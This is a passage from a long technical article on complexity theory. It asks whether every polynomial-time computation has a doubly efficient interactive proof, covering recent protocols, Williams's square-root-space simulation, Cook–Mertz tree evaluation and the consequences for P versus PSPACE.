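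For example, suppose a column contains the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. An honest prover sends two checksums: the sum of the numbers, 14, and the sum of each number multiplied by its position, 46. If a dishonest prover sends 17 and 55 instead, only one column fits these checksums and differs from the true column in a single entry. Its third entry is 7 instead of 4, because the first checksum is too large by 3 and the second by 9. The verifier can't work this out because it doesn't know the true column, but the argument only requires that at most one such column exists.

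A checksum of 2d numbers is enough to identify one column among all those that differ from the true one in at most d entries. The error-correcting codes that recover data from scratched discs use the same method. In the example with 65,536 rows, each column's checksum has 512 numbers.

An interactive proof of proximity is a protocol for inputs that are too long for the verifier to read in full. The verifier reads a small part of the input and rejects, with high probability, if the input is far from every valid one. It may accept an invalid input that is close to a valid one. Here the input is the matrix, and its distance from a valid matrix is roughly the number of rows that would have to change. The larger this distance, the fewer rows the verifier has to read, so about k/d rows remain.

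### How the protocol catches a single lie

Suppose one of the k claims is false. Let M be the true matrix, whose rows record what the machine does from each starting configuration. The proof of proximity is reliable only if M differs in more than d rows from every matrix that meets both conditions in step 3. Chen and colleagues show that M does, whatever checksums the dishonest prover sends.

If no matrix within d rows of M fits its checksums, then every matrix that fits them is already far from M, and the second condition isn't needed.

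Otherwise, the checksums fit exactly one matrix within d rows of M. Call it M′. The prover has committed to M′ even though it never sent it. The verifier compares checksums to make sure that the first and last columns of M′ contain the claimed starting and final configurations. Since one of the claims is false, M′ must contain a false short claim somewhere, because if every short claim were true, the deterministic machine would end in its true final configuration, not the false one. The call in step 2 therefore almost certainly gives a condition that M′ violates, which rules out the only matrix near M that fits the checksums.

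Either way, M is far from every matrix that meets both conditions, so the proof of proximity almost certainly produces a condition that the true contents of the remaining rows violate. The claim is still false, but it now concerns 256 rows instead of 65,536.

As in sum-check, the prover must commit itself before it learns the verifier's random choices, so it sends the checksums before step 2 begins.

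### Counting the recursive calls

Each call to the protocol leads to two more, one with shorter pieces and one with fewer rows. If d is equal to λ, the verifier's time V satisfies

V(t, k) = V(t/λ, kλ) + V(t, k/λ) + poly(λ, S).

It isn't obvious that this stays small, because the first of the two calls has more rows than before. To count the calls, write t = λ^i and k = λ^j. One call goes from (i, j) to (i − 1, j + 1), and the other goes to (i, j − 1). The protocol starts at (ρ, 0), where λ^ρ = T, and a branch ends when i reaches 0. Along each branch, the parties shorten the pieces exactly ρ times. At no point can they have reduced the rows more often than they have shortened the pieces, because j would then be negative. The number of such branches is the ρth Catalan number, which is at most 4^ρ.

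The best λ is a compromise between the number of calls and the work per call. Using few pieces creates many levels and therefore a huge number of calls, but each call takes a lot of work when there are many pieces, because the checksums alone take up about λ² · S bits when d = λ. The table below shows this for T = 2^64, or about 2 · 10^19 steps. The last column is the number of branches times λ², leaving out the factor for memory and all constants.

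| Pieces λ | Levels ρ | Branches | Branches · λ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 6 · 10^16 | 9 · 10^17 |
| 16 | 16 | 35 million | 9 · 10^9 |
| 256 | 8 | 1,430 | 9 · 10^7 |
| 65,536 | 4 | 14 | 6 · 10^10 |
| 4 billion | 2 | 2 | 4 · 10^19 |

The minimum is near λ = 2^√(log T), which is 256 here. There are then √(log T) levels, so λ and 4^ρ are both 2^O(√(log T)). Chen and colleagues prove that the verifier's time is at most S² · 2^O(√(log T)), up to factors that are logarithmic in S or depend on the permitted error.

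This factor grows more slowly than T^σ for every fixed σ > 0, but faster than any power of log T. Cut-and-choose needs only about log T configurations, and no known doubly efficient proof with statistical soundness is within a polynomial factor of that.

### From headline results to polynomial time

The recent papers fix a verifier that runs in time polynomial in n, allow polynomial memory, and bound how large T can be. Chen and colleagues reach T = n^O(log n), since 2^√(log T) is at most a fixed power of n exactly when log T is at most proportional to (log n)². For n = 10^6, n^(log n) is about 10^120. This way of stating the results can mislead a reader interested in P, because a polynomial-time verifier needs no prover for problems in P, so only the exact bounds matter there.

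| Result | Headline running time | Bound on the verifier's time | For polynomial T and S = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reingold and colleagues, 2016 | n^((log n)^δ) for a small δ | n · polylog(n) + S² · n^δ, for polynomial T | n^(2+δ) |
| Berger and colleagues, 2025 | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) | poly(n) · S | polynomial, with no near-linear guarantee |
| Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | n^O(log n) | S² · 2^O(√(log T)) | n² · 2^O(√(log n)) |
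| Rothblum, July 2026 | n^O(log n) | (n + S) · 2^O(√(log T)) | n · 2^O(√(log n)) |

Goldreich's survey states the 2016 bound, in which δ can be any constant above 0. This bound already gives a near-linear verifier for every polynomial-time computation that uses less than √n memory. For the 300-bit number, S² is 90,000, so with an input of a million symbols and a small δ, the verifier spends most of its time reading the input (again ignoring constants).

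If the memory is smaller than √n by a fixed power of n, the verifier is near-linear even in the strict sense. Goldreich's *Overview of the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of RRR* gives the example S = n^0.499. There S² is n^0.998, so δ = 0.002 keeps the second term of the bound at n. The number of rounds is constant for a fixed δ, but it grows roughly exponentially in 1/δ. With δ = 0.002, it could be around e^500, so the theorem is of no practical use this close to its limit. For S = n^0.4, δ = 0.2 is enough, and the same estimate gives e^5, or about 150 rounds.

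The 2016 theorem also covers randomised algorithms. The verifier tosses the algorithm's coins itself and sends the results to the prover, which then has to prove a claim about an ordinary deterministic computation. (A pseudorandom generator first reduces the number of coins if the algorithm uses too many.)

For polynomial T, the exponent of S matters more than the dependence on T. Chen and colleagues improve the factor n^δ to 2^O(√(log n)), but S² remains, so their bound still doesn't give a near-linear verifier when memory exceeds about √n. Berger and colleagues' bound for their batching step contains the square of the message length, and the messages have to carry whole configurations. Both papers made substantial progress on computations outside P, but neither stated bound raises the √n memory limit for computations in P.

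### Linear memory

In his 2018 survey, Goldreich posed the open problem of whether every problem that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time and linear space has a doubly efficient interactive proof (Problem 1.3). The answer would be yes if S² in the 2016 bound could be replaced by S.

Rothblum's Theorem 5.5 appears to settle the question in the liberal sense, which Goldreich also uses for proofs about small-memory computations. If T is polynomial and S is proportional to n, the verifier takes n · 2^O(√(log n)) steps, which is less than n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0 once n is large enough. A single protocol works for every ε, which is more than the liberal sense requires. The problem remains open in the strict sense, since 2^√(log n) grows faster than every power of log n.

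This answer follows from the theorem, but Rothblum does not highlight it. The paper is mainly about protocols that are secure only against cheating provers with limited computing power, and its introduction presents Theorem 5.5 as a by-product that matches Chen and colleagues' verification complexity. The two results match in their dependence on T, but Theorem 5.5 replaces S² with S, which is the important difference for Goldreich's problem. Both papers are preprints from the summer of 2026, so it is too early to treat the matter as closed.

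The improvement is plausible, because the messages in Chen and colleagues' protocol total only S · 2^O(√(log T)) bits. The square comes from the verifier's calculations in the proof of proximity. Their bound for this step multiplies the length of a row by the length of the description of the condition the matrix must meet. Both lengths are proportional to S, since a row consists of configurations and the description includes the checksums. In the proof of proximity that Rothblum uses, the corresponding bound adds these two lengths instead.

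Rothblum's recursion is also organised differently. It uses what he calls a honing protocol, which starts with a table of configurations and a claim about the computations that begin in them. It ends with a claim about a small fraction η of the rows. Given such a protocol for computations of length ℓ, the parties build one for length k · ℓ in three steps:

1. The prover sends a checksum of the table.
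2. The parties split every row into k pieces of length ℓ and run the shorter protocol on all the pieces. A fraction η of the pieces survives, but these may come from a fraction kη of the rows.
3. The parties run the shorter protocol again on a table in which they split only the surviving rows. They also check that the table fits the checksum.

Step 3 is needed because a row survives if any of its k pieces does, so with step 2 alone the fraction of surviving rows would grow by a factor of k at every level. After step 3, the fraction is at most η + (kη)². If η is at most 1/k³, this is at most (1 + 1/k) · η, so the fraction barely grows. As in Chen and colleagues' protocol, the checksum in step 1 guarantees that the true table is far from any table that would satisfy the claim. The second run is sound only if this holds.

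Two different configurations can, however, lead to the same configuration a step later, after which their computations are identical. If a false starting configuration merged with the true path, splitting the row would not spread the error over the pieces. Rothblum therefore assumes that the machine is reversible, meaning that it can also run backwards from each configuration on its path. Bennett showed in 1989 that a reversible machine can simulate any other in time polynomial in T and memory O(S · log T), so the assumption adds little overhead.

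The complete proof then resembles cut-and-choose. The prover sends a list of intermediate configurations, and the honing protocol usually discards at least half of the pieces between them. The prover then sends the midpoint of each remaining piece, which splits it in two, and the parties repeat the process on the halves. After about log T rounds, the pieces are short enough for the verifier to finish the computation itself. In cut-and-choose, the verifier loses track of a lie with probability 1/2 in each round. Here that probability is at most 1/(2 log T), so the total over all rounds is at most about 1/2, and repeating the proof makes it arbitrarily small.

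### The row of a million cells

The row of a million cells is a good test of this result because its memory is about as large as its input. With 10^12 rounds, T is 10^18, and 2^√(log T) is about 213. The exponent also includes a constant c that the theorem doesn't specify, so the verifier's time is roughly (n + S) · 213^c. The table shows the effect on the laptop, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Constant c | Verifier's time |
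|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 5 hours |
| 4 | 47 days |
| 5 | 28 years |

Running the program directly takes 32 years, so how much time checking saves depends on the constant c. In Rothblum's construction, the checksums contribute a factor of k³, where k = 2^√(log T), and doubling the number of calls at each level contributes about one more factor of k. This suggests c is around 4, although he notes that the power of k could be reduced.

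The new protocol would take 47 days, which is no better than the roughly 41 days the layer-by-layer protocol takes for the same computation. It is faster only for larger n. If the row has a billion cells and runs for 10^18 rounds, the same estimates make the new verifier about 16 times faster, and the gap keeps widening as n grows. The theorem therefore helps establish which problems have doubly efficient proofs, but it is of little use today for checking a computation of the original size.

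### Memory larger than the input

A polynomial-time computation can use much more memory than its input takes up. Suppose a program takes an input of a million symbols and works with a table of 10^12 entries. In each step it reads an entry, changes it and uses the result to decide which entry to read next. After 10^18 steps, it outputs one bit. No one knows how to turn every program of this kind into a shallow circuit, so the layer-by-layer protocol doesn't help in general. Rothblum's verifier would need at least n² steps, where n is the length of the input, because the table has about n² entries.

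All the protocols in this section, including cut-and-choose, have the prover send configurations or checksums at least as long as a configuration. Here a single configuration has at least 10^12 bits, which is more than a near-linear verifier has time to read, so a better recursion wouldn't solve this problem.

Sending a short fingerprint of each configuration instead would not give statistical soundness, which has to hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. There are far more configurations than short fingerprints, so many configurations must share a fingerprint, and such a prover could find a false configuration with the same fingerprint as the true one.

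## What would a yes prove about time and memory?

A cleverer protocol might avoid sending whole configurations, but a theorem in Goldreich's survey would still apply to it. If a problem has an interactive proof with a verifier that runs in near-linear time, it can be solved in near-linear memory, though this may take exponential time. A yes would therefore mean that every problem in P can be solved in near-linear memory, including problems whose fast algorithms all seem to need n^2 or n^100 memory cells.

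### Searching all conversations

Goldreich's proof is a brief remark that a machine with near-linear memory can emulate every possible interaction. *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space* (Joshua Cook, 2022) gives the bound as O(V) memory cells for a verifier that runs in time V. The details below are a reconstruction for verifiers that always accept true claims, as the definition requires.

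In V steps, a verifier can toss at most V coins, read and write at most V bits of messages, and use at most V memory cells. A machine can therefore store a complete conversation in about V bits. It sorts conversations into winning and losing ones, from the prover's point of view:

1. A complete conversation is winning if the verifier accepts for every sequence of coin tosses that fits the messages it sent.
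2. If the prover speaks next, the conversation so far is winning if at least one possible message leads to a winning conversation.
3. If the verifier speaks next, the conversation so far is winning if every possible message leads to a winning conversation.

The empty conversation is winning exactly when the claim is true. If the claim is true, the honest prover's strategy succeeds for every outcome of the coin tosses. If the claim is false, every strategy fails for at least half of the outcomes.

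The machine explores these conversations one branch at a time. It stores the current conversation, one sequence of coin tosses and the verifier's working memory. After finishing a branch, it passes a single bit (winning or losing) back up and reuses the same cells for the next possible message. If V is 10^7, there may be 2^(10^7) conversations, a number with three million digits, but the machine needs only a few tens of millions of cells.

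This search works even when soundness is very weak. In cut-and-choose, a liar almost always escapes, but the search examines both halves at every round, so it still finds the lie. The memory bound therefore holds for any protocol in which no false claim is certain to succeed. A similar search works for a debate between two provers, because the machine can try all the arguments on both sides.

### Why P would differ from PSPACE

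The second step uses the space hierarchy theorem, which Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis proved in 1965. It implies, for example, that some problem is solvable with n^3 memory cells but not with n^2. In one such problem, the input is the text of a program, and the correct answer is the opposite of the one the program gives when it runs on its own text with about n^2 cells. A machine with n^3 cells can solve this problem because it has room to run the program and count its steps, which lets it detect an infinite loop. A program that solved the problem with n^2 cells would have to give the opposite of its own answer when run on its own text, which is impossible.

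Near-linear memory, in both the strict and the liberal sense, is less than n^2 for large inputs. A yes would therefore mean that every problem in P can be solved in n^2 memory. The problem just described can be solved in polynomial memory but would then lie outside P, so P would differ from PSPACE. This conclusion follows directly from the two theorems, though Goldreich does not draw it when he states the upper bound.

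Most researchers already believe that P differs from PSPACE, so this consequence doesn't count against a yes. It does suggest that a yes would be very hard to prove, because researchers have tried for decades to separate the two classes without success. The first consequence, that near-linear memory would be enough for all of P, is more surprising.

P would differ from PSPACE even with a verifier slower than near-linear, as long as the same fixed exponent bounded its running time for every problem in P. Suppose that every problem in P had an interactive proof whose verifier takes at most about n^10 steps. The same search would put all of P within about n^10 memory, and the hierarchy theorem provides a problem that needs more than n^10 cells but at most n^11. Any other fixed exponent works in the same way. If the exponent could grow with the running time of the computation, every problem in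 P would meet the condition trivially, and the separation would not follow.

### What an all-powerful honest prover would change

The search doesn't depend on how long the honest prover runs. It only requires that some strategy succeed when the claim is true, and that strategy could be impossible to compute in practice. A near-linear verifier for every problem in P would therefore have the same two consequences even if the honest prover had unlimited computing power.

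A partial converse also holds with such a prover. Cook's protocol checks any computation with time T and space S, using a verifier that takes about S · log T + n steps and an honest prover that takes 2^O(S) steps. Since T is at most 2^O(S), the number of possible configurations, log T is at most proportional to S, and the verifier takes at most about S^2 + n steps. Together with the search, this means that a single polynomial can bound the verifier's time for every problem in P if and only if a single polynomial can bound the memory those problems need.

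A small-memory algorithm alone may not be enough to make the honest prover efficient. Goldreich's theorem gives two algorithms for every problem that has a doubly efficient proof. One runs the honest prover and the verifier, which takes polynomial time but perhaps a lot of memory. The other searches all conversations, which takes little memory but exponential time. The protocols for small-memory computations require a single algorithm that is fast and uses little memory.

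Goldreich asks which of these conditions, if either, describes the problems with doubly efficient proofs. He gives a reason to doubt that every such problem has a single algorithm that is both fast and uses about linear memory. The layer-by-layer protocol covers circuits of polynomial size and linear depth. A machine can evaluate such a circuit with about linear memory by following one path of gates at a time, but it may have to recompute shared gates exponentially often. It can also evaluate the circuit quickly by storing whole layers, but these may be much longer than the input. Nobody knows how to evaluate all such circuits both quickly and with about linear memory.

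### How much memory does a long computation need?

One way to see how much a yes would demand is to ask whether every program that takes T steps can be rewritten to use far fewer than T memory cells, with no limit on how much longer it then takes. In 1975 (journal version 1977), Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that about T/log T cells are enough for multitape Turing machines, simple computers that store their data on several tapes and move one cell at a time along each. For T = 10^18, log T is about 60, so their method reduces the memory by a factor of about 60.

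Theorists describe methods like theirs as a pebble game. The steps of the computation are points in a graph, and a pebble on a point means its result is in memory. A player may put a pebble on a point only when every point it depends on has a pebble, and may remove a pebble at any time. The memory used is the largest number of pebbles on the graph at once. In slides from October 2025, Williams notes that this approach has a memory lower bound proportional to T/log T, so a substantially better simulation needed a different method.

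Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any T-step computation on a multitape Turing machine can run in O(√(T log T)) memory. Many researchers had believed that no general simulation could reduce the memory to T^0.99, or to T raised to any other power below 1, and some had assumed this in their own theorems.

The table compares the two simulations with what a yes would imply, for inputs of length n = 10^6. It ignores constant factors, and the last column also ignores logarithmic ones.

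| Running time T | Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant | Williams | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^2 = 10^12 | 3 · 10^10 cells | 6 · 10^6 cells | 10^6 cells |
| n^3 = 10^18 | 2 · 10^16 cells | 8 · 10^9 cells | 10^6 cells |
| n^4 = 10^24 | 10^22 cells | 9 · 10^12 cells | 10^6 cells |
| n^10 = 10^60 | 5 · 10^57 cells | 10^31 cells | 10^6 cells |

For T = n^2, Williams's bound is proportional to n · √(log n), which is near-linear even in the strict sense, so the memory bound is no longer an obstacle to doubly efficient proofs for these computations. For T = n^3, the bound is about n^1.5, which in the running example means 8 · 10^9 cells, compared with 10^6. The obstacle remains for every exponent above 2, because no known simulation reduces those computations to near-linear memory in general.

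The boundary at n^2 depends on the type of machine. On a machine with two-dimensional tapes, Williams's exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the obstacle disappears only up to about n^1.5. For programs that can jump to any memory cell, such as the one with a table of 10^12 entries, he does not know how to improve on the memory bound of T/log T. Translating such a program for a multitape machine can turn T steps into about T^2, and the square root of T^2 is T, so his method then saves no memory. The method works if a small computation can predict which cells the program will visit, as it can for the row of a million cells.

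A similar result holds for circuits. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) shows how to evaluate a circuit with s gates, whatever its depth, in O(√(s log s)) memory. A circuit with n^2 gates therefore needs only near-linear memory.

### Williams's method

Williams first divides the T steps into time blocks of b steps, and each tape into tape blocks of b cells. An older construction changes the machine so that each tape head stays within one tape block during a time block. This adds one tape and increases the running time by only a constant factor. With T = 10^18, a good choice is b ≈ 8 · 10^9, which gives about 130 million time blocks.

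Simulating one time block requires only the machine's state at the end of the previous time block and the current contents of the tape blocks under its heads. Each of those tape blocks last changed in some earlier time block, or still holds its initial contents. So the result of a time block depends on a small, constant number of earlier results.

These dependencies form a graph, which Williams unfolds into a tree. The last time block is the root, its children are the blocks whose results it depends on, and so on back to the input. Several later blocks may use the same block's result, so the tree contains many copies of that block. The height is about T/b, and the number of nodes can be exponential in the height. The machine never stores this tree, since it can identify a node by its path from the root.

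To determine which tape blocks the heads visit, the machine needs only whether each head moves one block left, one block right or not at all after each time block. These movements are not available in advance, but recording them takes a constant number of bits per time block, so the machine can try every possible pattern of movements in turn. If a pattern is wrong, the simulation of some time block contradicts it. The node for that time block then outputs a failure marker, which passes up the tree to the root, and the machine tries the next pattern.

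The remaining task, tree evaluation, is to find the value at the root, given the values at the leaves and a function at each inner node. The obvious method works through the tree one branch at a time and stores a few b-bit values at every level. With T/b levels, this again takes about T cells, so the blocks and the tree save no memory by themselves.

### Computing with borrowed memory

The saving comes from an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It uses the same few b-bit registers at every level of the tree, even though they still hold data that other levels need. The algorithm can change a register as long as it restores the old contents afterwards.

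A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a node has to multiply the values of its two children, u = 2 and v = 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 7. The correct result is 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The only available registers hold the unrelated numbers x = 5 and y = 3. The machine runs three rounds, with w equal to 1, 2 and 4. In each round it multiplies both registers by w, adds u to the first and v to the second, computes the product of the registers, and then reverses the changes.

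| Multiplier w | First register, 5w + 2 | Second register, 3w + 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The products add up to 3, and dividing by the number of rounds gives 1, the correct result. Any other x and y would give the same result, because when (wx + u)(wy + v) is expanded, every term except uv contains w or w^2. The three multipliers add up to 7 and their squares add up to 21. Both sums are 0 modulo 7, so only three copies of uv remain.

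The same idea works for more complicated functions if they are written as polynomials and the number of multipliers is larger than the degree. The algorithm therefore replaces the function at each node with a low-degree extension. Williams's version uses a kind of field in which the final division isn't necessary. To compute a child's value, the machine calls the same procedure on that child, and the procedure adds the value to a register, whatever the register already contains.

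All levels share the registers, which take up about b bits. Each level also has to remember which multiplier it is using and how far it has got, which takes about log b bits. The total is therefore about

b + (T/b) · log b.

Larger blocks increase the first term and decrease the second. The two are about equal when b is close to √(T log T), which gives Williams's bound. This trick doesn't work in a pebble game, because a cell there can hold only one result at a time.

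### Why the simulation does not give an efficient prover

The simulation takes about 2^O(√(T log T)) steps. For the running example, this number has billions of digits, while the original program takes 10^18 steps. The simulation is this slow because evaluating the low-degree extension at a single point means adding up terms for all possible contents of the blocks involved, which takes 2^Θ(b) steps, and because the procedure calls itself for every multiplier at every level.

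Applying the protocols for small-memory computations to the simulation instead of the original program would not give a doubly efficient proof, because the honest prover would take exponential time. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the prover's time is polynomial in the running time of the algorithm it proves, which is exponential for the simulation. In Cook's protocol, the prover's time is exponential in the memory. Cook's verifier would also be slower than running the original program directly. Its time is about the memory of the algorithm being checked times the logarithm of that algorithm's running time. For the simulation, both factors are about √(T log T), where T is the original program's running time, so the verifier would take about T · log T.

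The honest prover doesn't have to save memory, however, so it could run the original program once and store the result of every time block. The tree may have exponentially many nodes, but they contain only about T/b different results. The difficulty is then the verifier's running time. For T = n^2, a block is short enough for a near-linear verifier to read, but there are almost n blocks, and checking them all takes about n^2 steps. Checking only a few isn't enough, because Williams's tree doesn't provide a way to spread a single error over many blocks. The verifier can't use low-degree extensions of the time blocks for this unless it can evaluate them quickly.

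Later work has improved other aspects of the method. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025), a preprint, uses the Cook–Mertz algorithm inside a proof system to reduce the prover's memory to about √T. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) applies a new tree-evaluation algorithm to Williams's reduction, which lowers the free memory needed by borrowing more memory that already holds other data. Neither paper provides a near-linear verifier for all of P.

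*Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) gives an algorithm that evaluates trees using very little memory, in time polynomial in the size of the whole tree, including a complete table of values for the function at every node. Williams's trees are exponentially large by this measure, so the algorithm would still take exponential time on them.

### Exponents below one half

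Reducing the exponent in Williams's theorem would remove the obstacle for longer computations. A simulation in T^(1/3) memory would handle running times up to n^3 in linear memory, and one in T^0.1 memory would handle n^10. If a simulation in T^ε memory existed for every ε > 0, every problem in P would have a linear-memory algorithm, because a computation of n^k steps could use ε = 1/k. Williams notes that P would then differ from PSPACE.

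A yes would have nearly the same effect for polynomial-time computations, because a computation of T = n^k steps could then run in near-linear memory, which is about T^(1/k). A proof of yes would therefore have to bring memory far below √T, at least when k is large. But even a simulation in T^ε memory for every ε > 0 would not prove a yes, since it might take exponential time, as Williams's does.

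The same reasoning gives a weaker result without any unproved assumption. If multitape machines could solve every linear-memory problem in n^1.99 steps, Williams's simulation would solve them all in slightly less than linear memory, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem. So some linear-memory problems take almost n^2 steps. Separating P from PSPACE would require a linear-memory problem that takes more than n^k steps for every k.

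Williams explains why the machine can't lower the exponent by directly applying the simulation to itself. Each time block is a shorter computation, so recursion would divide it into smaller blocks to save memory again. But the Cook–Mertz algorithm has to evaluate a low-degree extension of each time block, and simulating the block on ordinary inputs is not enough. Recursion might be possible if the machine could evaluate these extensions in small memory, but Williams sees reason to think this will be difficult.

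His reason comes from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. A formula's extension with degree one in each variable is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and nonzero at almost every point over a large field if it is satisfiable. Evaluating the extension at one random point would therefore solve the problem. Doing this in substantially fewer than 2^n steps would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard satisfiability is. This argument is only indirect evidence against recursion, because it concerns time and not memory. Williams also points out that it does not seem to rule out fast evaluation of extensions of somewhat higher degree.

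Even the logarithmic factor has proved hard to remove. *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an unofficial web page that tracks the problem, still listed √(T log T) as the record in August 2026. A preprint by Nye claimed a bound of O(√T), but Nye acknowledged an error and withdrew it in January 2026. No known lower bound rules out a much better simulation.

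## What would a no prove, and is there evidence for it?

If P equaled L, every polynomial-time computation would have a doubly efficient interactive proof, because every problem in L has shallow circuits that the layer-by-layer protocol can check. Some polynomial-time computation would have no such proof if P equaled PSPACE, because a yes answer implies that P and PSPACE differ. Most researchers believe that P lies strictly between L and PSPACE, in which case neither argument applies.

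A no would prove that P differs from L, and a yes would prove that P differs from PSPACE. The space hierarchy theorem shows that L differs from PSPACE, so at least one of these must be true, but nobody has proved either. Since most researchers expect both to be true, neither consequence makes one answer more likely.

### Lower bounds that a no would require

A no would also separate P from NC, since the layer-by-layer protocol covers all of NC. It would prove more than that, because Goldreich states the theorem behind the protocol for uniform circuits of any near-linear depth. For an input of a million symbols, an NC circuit of depth (log n)^3 has about 8,000 layers. Roughly, a no would mean that even a million layers are not enough to solve some problem in P.

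The protocol needs circuits that a program with very little memory can generate, so even if the answer is no, every problem in P might still have shallow circuits that take more memory to generate.

A no in the liberal sense would also mean that some problem in P has no algorithm that runs in both polynomial time and near-linear memory. This follows from Rothblum's theorem, which gives a doubly efficient proof in that sense for every problem that has such an algorithm. The theorem comes from a 2026 preprint, but the 2016 protocol already gives a weaker version for algorithms that use n^0.499 memory cells.

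Present methods are very far from proving anything like this. *An Ancient Conjecture on Primes* (2019), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, mentions in passing that polynomial time could still equal logarithmic space. So nobody can show that even one problem in P needs more than logarithmic space. Nobody can show it for satisfiability either, although all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

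The construction behind the space hierarchy theorem doesn't help. To rule out every program that uses n^2 memory cells, it has to run programs that may take exponentially many steps, so the resulting problem may lie outside P. To keep the problem in P, the construction has to stop after n^k steps for some fixed k. It then rules out every program that takes substantially fewer steps, but a slower polynomial-time program might still solve the problem with very little memory.

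Aaronson (2011) says in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the hard part of complexity theory is comparing two different resources, such as time and memory. Williams's theorem led to one of the few successful comparisons, which showed that some problems solvable in linear memory take almost n^2 steps. Researchers had expected such a result but had no idea how to prove it, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). This result is a lower bound on time, but a no answer requires a lower bound on memory or depth.

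These lower bounds are necessary for a no but not sufficient. For example, if P differs from NC, then linear programming has no shallow circuits of polynomial size, but the prover can still send an optimal solution and its multipliers for the verifier to check. Proving a no requires ruling out every possible protocol. The only known general way to do this is to find a problem in P that needs more than near-linear memory, however long the algorithm runs.

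### When the fast algorithm and the small algorithm differ

The known theorems settle the question in two of three possible situations. The table uses the liberal sense of near-linear.

| Memory needed for problems in P | Doubly efficient proofs for all of P? |
|---|---|
| Every problem has one algorithm that takes polynomial time and near-linear memory | Yes, by Rothblum's theorem |
| Some problem needs more than near-linear memory, even with unlimited time | No, by Goldreich's upper bound |
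| Every problem has a near-linear-memory algorithm, but for some problem no such algorithm takes polynomial time | Unknown |

In the strict sense, Rothblum's bound is slightly too large, so the first row would not be enough for a yes.

The last row may look odd, since one would expect a problem with a fast algorithm and a small algorithm to have one that is both. But consider the problem of deciding whether a directed graph with a million points has a route from one point to another. One method explores outwards from the start and marks every point it reaches. It is fast, but the marks take up a million bits. Another method tries every point as a possible midpoint of the route and then treats each half in the same way. It needs only about a thousand bits, since it never stores more than 20 levels of midpoints, but it can take about 10^126 steps. No one knows a polynomial-time method whose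 memory is at most a power of log n. (A verifier could simply run the fast method here, so this problem illustrates the gap without being a hard case for proofs.)

Goldreich's Problem 1.5 is about this gap. It asks for a proof of, or evidence against, at least one of two conjectures:

- Every problem in P that some algorithm solves in near-linear memory, however slowly, has a doubly efficient proof.
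- Every problem with a doubly efficient proof has a randomised algorithm that takes polynomial time and near-linear memory.

Every problem in P has a doubly efficient proof if and only if every problem in P can be solved in near-linear memory and the conjecture about proofs is true. If the conjecture is false, any counterexample is a problem in P with no doubly efficient proof, so the answer is no.

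Suppose the conjecture about algorithms is true, and some problem in P has a fast algorithm and a near-linear-memory algorithm, but no single algorithm that achieves both, even with randomness. By the conjecture, a doubly efficient proof for this problem would imply that a single algorithm does achieve both. The problem therefore could not have a doubly efficient proof, and the answer would again be no.

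The reason to doubt the conjecture about algorithms is that circuits of linear depth have doubly efficient proofs, but nobody knows how to evaluate all such circuits both quickly and in near-linear memory. For a uniform circuit with a million layers of 10^12 gates each, the fast method takes about 10^18 steps and stores 10^12 bits. The small-memory method needs a few million bits, but it may visit gates 2^1,000,000 times, a number with about 300,000 digits. Under the same assumptions as before, the laptop would check the layer-by-layer proof in about four seconds.

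Goldreich therefore suggests a milder version, which covers only problems whose proofs take a constant number of rounds. The layer-by-layer protocol for circuits of linear depth doesn't cast doubt on this version, because it uses more rounds than the circuit has layers.

Little is known about the conjecture on proofs either. Goldreich writes that it would be interesting to prove it for any memory bound that grows faster than log n. An algorithm that uses memory proportional to log n is automatically fast. An algorithm that uses (log n)^2 bits, or about 400 for an input of a million symbols, has about 10^120 possible configurations, so it may be very slow.

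### The natural candidate for a no

A good candidate is the problem of deciding whether a given multitape Turing machine accepts a given input within n^k steps, where k is a large constant and n is the combined length of the machine's description and the input. Using multitape machines keeps the comparison with Williams's theorem simple. The problem is in P for every fixed k, because another machine can simulate the given one for n^k steps with little overhead.

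This problem is also at least as hard to check as any other problem that takes about n^k steps. The parties can translate any such problem into this one by writing its program in front of the input, which adds a fixed number of symbols. Because the input stays almost the same length, a near-linear verifier remains near-linear, whereas the translation into a linear program made the input as long as the whole computation.

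If this problem has a doubly efficient proof for every k, so does every problem in P. A protocol for one value of k also covers all smaller values, since a program with a smaller time limit can stop early. A no answer would therefore mean that the problem has no doubly efficient proof for any k above some threshold.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that no algorithm can solve this problem in much less than n^k steps, so for k = 3 a near-linear-time verifier can't solve it without the prover. We know much less about how much memory the problem requires. For k = 2, running the program directly can use n^2 memory cells. Williams's simulation uses only near-linear memory but takes exponential time, and no known algorithm avoids both the n^2 memory and the exponential time. For k = 100, Williams's bound is about n^50 cells, so a yes answer would require reducing memory use enormously further.

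The problem is a natural candidate because the program can be anything. It need not have shallow circuits, short certificates or a small memory, so none of the known protocols applies in general. But nobody has shown that large memory is unavoidable, and a future protocol might not need any of these properties.

### What researchers say they believe

Aaronson calls the related claim that P differs from PSPACE "an extremely secure conjecture" and reports that complexity theorists believe space is more powerful than time. If they are right, some problems can be solved with polynomial memory but not in polynomial time. That would not settle whether some problem in P needs more than n, or n^2, memory cells.

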